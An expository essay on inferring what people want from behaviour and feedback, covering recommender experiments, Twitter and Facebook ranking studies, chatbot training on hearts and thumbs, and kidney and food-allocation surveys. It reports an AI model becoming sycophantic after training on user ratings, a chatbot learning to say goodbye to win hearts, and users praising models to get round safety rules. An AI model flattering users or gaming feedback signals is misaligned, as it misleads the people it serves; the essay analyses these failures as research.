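Some behaviour will be both habitual and reflective. Treiman and colleagues write that people change their behaviour to instil "desired routines" in AI, and a routine can begin as a decision. A driver who signals at an empty junction no longer thinks about it, but her habit is good evidence of what she wants because she would probably defend it if asked. An experimenter could ask the St. Louis participants whether they would defend their habits.

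### Letting people revise, then asking what the AI should copy

A suitable experiment would start with all participants playing the ultimatum game without any mention of training, to establish a baseline. The researchers would then tell a randomly chosen half that an AI will learn from their next set of choices. The other half would play the same offers again without being told this.

*Prosocial behavior and gender* describes how Grimm and Mengel added a delay for ultimatum-game responders. In one treatment, 126 people answered as soon as they saw the offer, filled in a questionnaire and could then change their answer. In another, 132 people filled in the questionnaire before answering. Using both treatments would help here, because the first shows whether people have second thoughts and the second leaves them no earlier answer to defend.

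Some participants would spend the delay writing reasons for and against accepting, and others would do something unrelated. The instructions should not mention fairness or earnings, because Philippsen and colleagues' third experiment suggests that mentioning either one could shift the result toward it.

The delay matters because people rarely reconsider a choice right after making it. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet on the pairs that divided people, 12 to 14 per cent of participants' answers went against the answer they themselves gave more often to the same pair. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same question would differ nearly a fifth of the time, even with no new information.

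Researchers would therefore need to compare revisions in the two groups and check whether the revisions mostly go one way. If 20 per cent of people without the notice and 30 per cent of people with it changed a given answer, a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The largest group in the 2023 St. Louis experiments had 127 people.

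Several weeks later, participants would play again with no AI learning from them, some under time pressure and some without. They would then see both of their earlier sets of choices and say which an AI should copy. The researchers should not reveal which set came with the training notice or which took longer, because participants who knew which choices were slow might pick them for that reason alone. In *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a series of 13 studies with 3,066 participants, people consistently rated deliberate reasoning above intuitive reasoning. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people did so even when both kinds of thinker were equally accurate.

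| Test | If the extra rejections were a quick reaction or a habit | If they followed a considered standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to revise after a delay | People withdraw many of them | People keep most of them |
| Later session with no AI learning | They persist mainly under time pressure | They persist when people have time to think |
| Which choices should the AI copy? | The baseline choices | The training-aware choices |

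The last question should have two versions, one about an AI that will bargain for the participant and one about an AI that will bargain for strangers. A participant who still rejects $3 but wants the AI to accept it for her has probably kept a habit she doesn't endorse. One who has gone back to accepting $3 but wants the AI to refuse it for everybody may have thought carefully both times. In the second case, a learner should use her training-aware choices when it bargains for strangers and her baseline choices when it bargains for her.

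## Explicit feedback and behavioural traces in feeds and chatbots

Few companies could ask their users to come back weeks later and compare two sets of their own choices, so they have to learn from the data their products already produce. Some of these data are *explicit labels*, such as ratings and comparisons, which people give in order to tell a system what they prefer. The rest are *behavioural traces*, such as how long someone listened to a song before skipping it. Traces are not always baseline choices, because people who use recommender systems often know that the system is learning from what they do, and some act accordingly. Developers therefore can't assume that traces are free of self-presentation, or that only training-aware labels reflect considered preferences.

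### Skipping a song you like

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two ways of responding to recommendations. Under the *naive policy*, a person does whatever she enjoys most with the item in front of her. Under the *strategic policy*, she also considers how her behaviour will affect what the system recommends next:

Naive: maximise U₁

Strategic: maximise the expected value of U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

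U₁ is what she gets from the current item, and the other terms are what she gets from later ones. If there are no later recommendations, the two policies are the same. They resemble the policies of the literal and pedagogic humans in the robot experiments, although the strategic user may be quite wrong about how the system learns.

Suppose a cat video is worth 3 to a woman. She believes her next ten recommendations will all be cat videos if she watches it, worth 1 each to her by then, and a mix of videos worth 2 each if she skips it. Watching is worth 13 in total and skipping is worth 20, so she skips. A learner that assumed the naive policy would infer that she didn't want to see the video.

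Cen and colleagues tested for this with a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told about half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new artists at the end, and told the others that the aim was to learn what music people like in general. Everyone then had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

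People who thought likes and dislikes counted most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted most. Those who had heard nothing about the algorithm fell in between. Participants who expected to receive recommendations themselves liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to provide more feedback.

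Both halves of the sample knew that an algorithm would learn from them so, as in Frankfurt, the comparison shows the effect of having a personal stake in the training, not of finding out about it.

Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. First, each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Second, behaviour changed in ways that no instruction had mentioned. People who expected recommendations used the playback controls more, and people who were told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes. Third, the way people responded varied with age. Expecting recommendations led to 5.6 extra quick skips among younger participants and 1.3 among older ones.

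The use of playback controls is the best evidence here, because nothing suggested to participants that it mattered. The fall in likes is weaker evidence, since someone told that listening time counts may well infer that the researchers would prefer her not to use the buttons. The age difference in quick skips was the only significant result in nine comparisons between the age groups, so it could easily be due to chance.

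After the experiment, the researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, and about 47 per cent described doing so on real platforms. The question included examples, which may have prompted some of the answers. The 47 per cent is also a rough figure, because ChatGPT sorted the replies into categories in ten sessions and its totals varied widely between them. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect their recommendations, and others use a private window to check something without changing what they are shown later.

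A platform can badly misread strategic behaviour. If a new algorithm attracts more likes, users may be enjoying its recommendations, or they may dislike them and be trying to steer it elsewhere. Still, strategic behaviour can be informative. Someone who skips a guilty-pleasure song because she doesn't want twenty more like it is choosing what her feed will contain in future, and this may be more useful to a recommender than knowing that she would have enjoyed the song.

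### Staying longer than you want to

A user who never thinks about the algorithm can still leave misleading traces, because people act on impulse in ways they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps and may be worse off if the host takes that as a reason to refill it.

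In their model, a person looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more on reflection. There is also a probability *p* that the item pulls her on to the next one by impulse, whether or not she has had enough. They call *p* the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth *v* to her while she still wants more and nothing afterwards, and she could always get *W* by spending the time elsewhere. If she visits at all:

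Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, one term covers the part of the session she wants and the other covers the part she spends there on impulse. With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform could lengthen her sessions from five items to eight in two very different ways:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to her |
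|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

A platform that measures only session lengths can't tell the last two feeds apart, even if it wants to make her happy. If it keeps raising *p*, her sessions will lengthen to ten items, where the net benefit is zero. Beyond that she stops visiting, and the platform loses one of its most engaged users without any warning in the data.

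Moreish content isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if *v* rises along with *p*, longer sessions can go with greater benefit up to a point. Their model also makes the normative assumption that what she wants on reflection is her real preference. But it suggests that return visits are a better trace than session length. She decides on reflection whether to open the app at all, so coming back is evidence that she expects to benefit, though not of how much. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) finds the same gap between behaviour and judgement outside social media. An algorithm that learns to predict radiologists' diagnoses will predict what they say in the moment, not the reflective judgement the hospital wanted.

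In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms trained on hurried choices reproduce biases that people show less when they take their time. The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, who were randomly assigned names that signalled race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

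People without time pressure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely to. A ranking algorithm trained on the unhurried choices placed recommendations from the person's own group about one position higher than the others, and one trained on the hurried choices placed them 2.7 positions higher.

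The difference between the hurried and unhurried groups is less certain than the summary suggests. Based on the reported significance levels, the standard error for the unhurried group is about 0.8 points, and if the hurried group's is similar, the gap between 1.4 and 3.1 could be chance. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower in the hurried one. Yet the algorithm trained on the hurried choices again showed more favouritism (3.3 positions against 1.9). Agan and colleagues explain that algorithms average out individual noise, and that a ranking can turn small differences in choices into large differences in position. That explains how a bias too small to detect in people's choices could show up in an algorithm's ranking, but not why the algorithm showed more favouritism when trained on the hurried choices,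 which had shown slightly less.

They also examined two Facebook rankings. The News Feed learns largely from quick reactions to posts, while People You May Know learns from decisions about whom to add as a friend, which users said they consider more carefully. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the same race, even when users had said they wanted to see both equally. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India.

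The explicit ratings in this study may be distorted. Users rated each post aloud or on screen during a video call, while an interviewer watched. A white user who wanted to appear unprejudiced might have overstated her interest in a Black friend's posts, which would make the News Feed look biased by comparison. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same wish should have affected ratings of suggested friends too. The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because they asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to befriend them, and a question about familiarity gives users much less opportunity to look good.

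### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behavioural traces with explicit labels on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

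Users rated the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so on politics they were spending time on a selection they said they liked less.

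For tweets in general, the engagement ranking did at least as well as showing the newest tweets, which is a better result for behavioural traces than critics might expect. But showing the newest tweets is a weak baseline, and the method can't show how much better a feed based on labels would have been if it had drawn on everything Twitter had available.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on users' ratings by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten they rated highest. The feed contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so ranking by users' ratings won't necessarily make a feed fairer. In Agan and colleagues' Facebook data, people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking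 did, but Twitter users who thought about what they wanted still chose tweets from their own political side. They may endorse that preference on reflection, in which case a learner that corrects it as an impulsive bias would misread what they value.

### What traces can show that ratings cannot

Despite these faults, traces have large advantages, and they are far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe survey answers or clicks on a "do not recommend" button, whereas every visit produces a record of what the user opened, read and ignored. Ratings also come disproportionately from people willing to make the effort, and a system that learns only from ratings may serve everyone else badly.

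A trace can also record a real sacrifice. A reader gives up twenty minutes to read a long article, but she can tell a survey that she wants more foreign news without giving up anything or ever having to read any. The same problem arises when people make generous choices that require no sacrifice from them, so it affects taste as much as morals.

Finally, people can leave useful traces without knowing what they like. A listener may be unable to explain what a dozen of her favourite songs have in common, or may sincerely give the wrong explanation, and a learner can still find the pattern. Labels ask for more self-knowledge than many people have. (Traces only help with things people do anyway. Hardly anyone allocates kidneys in daily life, so the designers of allocation systems have to ask.)

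Some traces have these advantages more than others. Adding a friend or returning to a site after a week away takes some thought, while lingering on an infuriating post takes none. A developer who distrusts impulsive behaviour can keep using traces instead of switching to labels, and give more weight to those that people leave deliberately, though deliberate behaviour is also easier to use strategically.

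### Ratings, thumbs and hearts

Chatbot developers, by contrast, started with explicit labels. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers collect these labels from human experts. The experts know they are training an AI because that is their job, so developers have no baseline choice, made without that knowledge, to recover.

But the annotators are usually not judging on their own behalf. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. An annotator who prefers the shorter of two answers may like short answers, or may have read an instruction to favour them. Her label is good evidence of what the company wants, but it doesn't establish whether users want the same thing.

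Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on users' heart reactions to its messages. They call these signals implicit because nobody asked users for them. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart and rewarded the chatbot for those answers, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
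|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and, at the higher weight, started ending conversations for no reason. Users had often given hearts to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

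The 28 per cent rise amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7 per cent rise is less certain than its p value of 0.034 suggests, because the researchers assigned users to the different chatbots but treated every message as an independent observation. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the score came from a model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, and a lonely user may reasonably value warmth more than those annotators did. But valuing warmth doesn't justify a chatbot that answers a greeting by saying goodbye.

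Although users pressed a button, a heart in this setting is more like a trace than a label, because interpreting a signal depends on what the person meant by it. The heart records a friendly gesture towards the chatbot, and most users probably didn't intend it as an instruction about how the chatbot should treat everybody.

### How ratings contributed to a flattering chatbot

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down looks like a clearer label. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

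OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

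OpenAI describes a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and gives no figures isolating the effect of user ratings. Its account therefore does not show that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The testing failed for a related reason. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in such a test too, so the test was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

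OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that means looking for evidence of what users want on reflection. Long-term signals are hard to use, however. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, but they caution that retention itself is much harder to predict from particular answers.

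People gave these explicit ratings knowingly, yet they still rewarded answers that were bad for them. Pressing a button after a pleasant reply takes no more reflection than lingering on a tweet. OpenAI doesn't report what users thought the ratings were for. Some may have been trying to improve the model for everyone, and others only reacting to being told they were right.

### Learning from what the user says next

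Most chatbot users never press a feedback button, but they often react in words, such as by asking for a shorter answer, pointing out an error or repeating the question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined such reactions in two public collections of conversations. They read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of users' messages in the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

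A person who writes "shorter, please" normally wants a shorter answer now and isn't thinking about future versions of the model. In that respect her message is a behavioural trace, although it reads like a label. But the users in these two collections had some idea that others would use their data. WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot, and the other collection came from a site where people go to compare chatbots.

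Praise was an especially poor guide. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On the comparison site, many praised answers came from attempts to get round a model's safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further. These users were acting strategically within a single conversation, and a developer who rewarded whatever earned praise would train the model to comply with such attempts.

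Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about in light of the complaints, then trained another model on the rewritten answers. This improved performance on a benchmark of short questions written by people but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results by a different method, which doesn't require anyone to classify messages as praise or complaint. After a user has replied, they show the model the original request again together with the reply, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. Their training signal for each word (strictly, each *token*, a word or part of one) is:

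Signal = log [probability given the request and the user's reply / probability given the request alone]

If a user asks for a plain yes or no and gets a whole sentence, she may repeat that she wanted one word. Given this reply, the model is much less likely to produce the rest of the sentence. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.6 to 0.15, its signal is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely next time without the user having to say which words were wrong.

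Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval measures whether the model follows precise instructions. The last column covers hard mathematics and coding requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
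| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, so ordinary conversations contain a usable signal. One gain was 8.2 points, but the rest were modest, and those of a few tenths of a point are too small to mean much. The smallest model also got worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method maximises what the user really values under idealised assumptions about how users reply, but a user who praises a model to get round its safety rules doesn't fit those assumptions.

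Benchmarks may understate the value of user feedback, because the judges aren't told what the user was missing. Liu and colleagues had an automatic judge compare answers that a stronger model wrote using a complaint with answers it wrote from scratch. The judge preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19 per cent of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48 per cent when it was. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) supports this interpretation. In real conversations, revisions that used the user's feedback fixed the problem 16 to 27 per cent more often than revisions made without it. Where the model couldn't fix the problem without feedback, a strong language model acting as judge often failed to identify the corrected answer.

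Developers who replace users with AI judges to save money would lose this information. But satisfying one user's complaint doesn't show that other users would want the same change. Even in Liu and colleagues' more favourable comparison, using the complaint did no better than starting again with a stronger model.

### Letting a few labels interpret many traces

Labels are scarce and traces are ambiguous, so a developer might use the labels to find out what the traces mean. In the thesis on learning from many signals, Milli treats a post's value to a user as something nobody can observe directly, like intelligence or depression in psychology. Likes, replies and clicks are all evidence of that value. To find out how strong each kind of evidence is, Milli starts with one rare signal that has a fairly clear meaning, such as pressing "don't show me this".

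A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose 20 per cent of the posts in a feed are ones that users don't value, a figure the developer might get from a survey. She then looks at what people do with the posts they reject by pressing the button. If they treat the other posts they don't value in the same way, she can work out the rest by subtraction:

| Behaviour | All posts | Rejected posts | Valued posts (inferred) | Chance that the user values a post, given the behaviour |
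|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingers on it | 40% | 30% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Likes it | 10% | 1% | 12.3% | 98% |

Before the developer knows anything about a user's behaviour, the chance that the user values a post is 80 per cent. Lingering on the post raises it only to 85 per cent, while a like raises it to 98 per cent. She can apply these figures to every user, including the great majority who never press the like button.

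Milli applied the full method to millions of Twitter users. The evaluation was qualitative and checked how well the model captured the intended idea of value, so it doesn't show that people were happier with the resulting feed.

The developer's inference assumes that people treat rejected posts like other posts they don't value. That may be wrong, because people who press the button may be the strategic users whom Cen and colleagues describe, and they may scroll past bad posts quickly so that the algorithm doesn't show them more. Suppose the button-pressers are a small and unusual minority, and users as a whole linger on 60 per cent of the posts they don't value because such posts make them angry. Users would then linger on only 35 per cent of the posts they do value, and lingering would lower the chance that they value a post from 80 to 70 per cent. The developer would have wrongly counted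 lingering as evidence that they value it.

Another part of the thesis deals with temptation, using an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses from it. Someone who never gives in to temptation has no reason to want a shorter menu, but someone who does might prefer an app that offers only news to one that also offers short videos, because she knows she would watch the videos. Milli proves that a learner that observes only what she watches, and assumes she is rational, can't recover what she wanted beforehand. A learner that is given her comparisons between menus can, if she correctly anticipates her own temptation. The number of comparisons needed for an approximate answer grows only a little faster than the number of items.

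The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can be informative too. In Milli's example, a robot is about to do something wrong. If its owner switches it off instead of correcting it, she probably thinks the mistake is serious. Similarly, a chatbot user who reports an answer tells the developer more than a user who rephrases her question, and a learner that treated both as "negative feedback" would miss the difference.

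Labels help developers interpret traces only if they mean what the developers think they mean. If Meta had used hearts as labels, it would have counted the friendliest traces as the most valuable, and thumbs-up ratings might have favoured agreement in the same way. Developers could get better labels by asking a random sample of users, not just those who like pressing buttons, some time after the conversation. For example, they could ask the next day whether the advice had helped and whether the user would want the chatbot to answer that way again.

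A chatbot could also help users think about such questions before they answer. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms can act as "thought partners", correcting people's mistakes without assuming that everyone wants the same thing. If the answers will be used as training data, the helper should not be the model that will learn from them, because a chatbot that had learned to please its users could talk them into approving of it.

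## What people say when asked how an AI should decide

People who rate a chatbot's answer are mostly thinking of their own conversation. Some researchers instead ask people how an AI should treat strangers, such as which food pantry should get a donation or which patient should get a kidney. They use the answers as evidence of what people think is right, which is reasonable only if people would stand by those answers. Whether people would depends heavily on how the researchers ask the question.

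### Two ways of telling an algorithm who should get the food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers who drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff choose a recipient for each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff build an algorithm to recommend recipients.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty, the date of their last donation and a few other factors, and a learning algorithm estimated how much weight the participant gave to each. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules and tried them on a few cases. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.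 Each participant then saw their learned model and their rule-based model, labelled only X and Y, along with the test cases on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, and said which model better represented their beliefs.

Of the 15 people who finished, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about 30 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that comparisons capture people's beliefs better than rules do.

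The learned models also predicted new answers better than the written rules did. For the 14 participants with full results, the models matched an average of 83 per cent of answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules matched 78 per cent. But the learned models had an advantage, because they had been fitted to questions of exactly this kind. For three participants the written rule did better, in one case by 80 per cent to 56.

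Many of the participants who chose the learned model did so because they had built it last, so it reflected what they thought by then. Others liked that it weighted the factors more finely. Four of the five who chose their own rule thought their rule weighed the factors better, since the learned models could include weights they disagreed with, such as a steady bonus for larger organisations. The fifth, who represented a recipient organisation, didn't trust his own comparisons. The learned model predicted his answers 90 per cent of the time and his rule only 76 per cent, but he believed that policy should come from principles, so he wanted to set a rule and accept whatever followed from it.

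An administrator at the charity made the opposite choice. When she wrote her rule, she favoured poorer neighbourhoods. The comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and in them she gave more weight to travel time. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her operational habits, but chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She expressed different priorities under the two methods even though she knew throughout what the algorithm was for.

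Using both methods seems to have helped people work out what they thought. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she used the next set of comparisons to check whether she could apply that consistently. This resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium on a small scale, since she tested a principle against cases and used it to correct how she judged them. Most participants retrained their learned models after writing a rule, so the final models don't represent their first reactions.

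Lee and colleagues then compared the participants' stated views with the charity's past behaviour. They used 23 individual models, some learned and some written as rules, to rank the possible recipients. They combined the rankings by giving recipients points by rank, with more weight for some groups of participants than others. They then ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Staff had given 70 per cent of these donations to 20 per cent of the organisations. Inequality fell from 68 under the staff to 42 under the algorithm on the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one organisation gets everything. The algorithm would also have sent food to poorer areas and made the median trip slightly shorter.

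According to Lee and colleagues, the staff fell into the old pattern unintentionally, because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently. A value learner trained on the dispatch records would have inferred a preference from what was only a lapse of memory. The improvement was found in a simulation, though, and some of it may have come from the algorithm's ability to consider hundreds of recipients at once, which a busy dispatcher can't do.

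*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by some of the food-rescue project's researchers, describes the participants as exceptionally thoughtful. They may have taken care because they knew their answers would shape a real service, or because people who give up several hours for a charity's algorithm are careful anyway. The project can't separate these explanations because it had no group that answered the same questions without knowing what the answers were for.

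### From kidney choices to priority scores

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they can't accept. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public how to break the ties.

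The researchers first asked 100 people to imagine a country writing a new allocation policy and to name features of patients that it morally ought, or ought not, to consider. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, came up 53 times as something to consider and 5 times as something to ignore, and general health 44 times and 9 times.

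Another 289 people then imagined having a single kidney to give. They chose between patients who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had had skin cancer, in all 28 pairings of eight profiles. The researchers fitted a score *p* to each profile with the Bradley–Terry model:

Probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first over the second. The scores reflect how often people choose one patient over another. As Freedman and colleagues point out, they don't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. Everybody might agree on a choice while thinking it hardly matters.

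For this reason, they used the scores only to break ties, and never gave up a transplant to favor a higher-scoring patient. In simulations, the order of the profiles mattered, but the size of the gaps between scores made little difference. Although the scores only broke ties, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Nearly all the effect was on patient-donor pairs with blood types that are hard to match.

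People answered questions about policy in the first survey, while in the second they chose which of two patients would get the only available kidney. Someone who thought drinking should be irrelevant could say so in the first survey, but in the second they had to pick a patient even when the two differed only in their drinking.

### People who would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin.

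| Group | People | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the less popular patient | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 60 | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 62 | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People chose the coin flip in 30 per cent of their answers. A developer might ignore those answers or count each as half a vote for each patient. The more popular patient would get 89 per cent of the votes if they were ignored and 77 per cent if they were split, but got 83 per cent from the people who had to choose. Both differences are statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced, so they had a leaning but didn't think it should decide who got the kidney.

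McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. An AI trained on the forced choices would learn to always favour the lighter drinker, even though most of the people who trained it thought one drink a week was too weak a reason to choose between the patients.

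In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to individual people's answers, and no single model fit everyone best. Some people seemed to flip the coin when the patients were nearly equal, and others when both had a strong claim. So the AI can't safely treat every coin flip as a tie, and it would need to ask people why they chose to flip.

### Whether people stand by their answers

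Someone with a considered preference should give the same answer when asked again. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated choices about who should get a kidney, people were consistent in clear cases but often answered differently on the pairs that divided participants. In the larger study, only 5 of the 52 people whose answers they analysed chose the same way every time on all six repeated pairs.

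People changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, even on the same pair of patients. On one pair, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual ones took 9.1. Slower people may be less consistent, but the result is another reason not to treat a slow answer as a considered one.

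Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. Models of different people agreed only slightly less often, on 73 per cent. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. Fitting a model to one session's answers therefore accounts for a little over half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

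A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 kidney choices within two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session. If those who stayed were more careful than those who left, the true rate is higher.

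Models of the same person also differed more the further apart the sessions were. Random slips would be as common a day later as a week later, so some people's way of deciding must have drifted. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer features could mean that a person had worked out what mattered, or that she was bored after a few hundred kidney choices. Her choices look the same in both cases, but the AI should follow the later ones only if she had worked out what mattered.

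Asking people to explain themselves helps with this. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they made such choices. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some decisions or said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent.

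Suppose a woman thinks that having children should count in a patient's favour, but that the number of children shouldn't. A linear model that adds a fixed weight for each child will give a parent of three a larger advantage than a parent of one. It may still predict most of her choices, but she would reject this weighting if she saw it. The food-rescue participants who chose their written rules had a similar complaint about organisation size.

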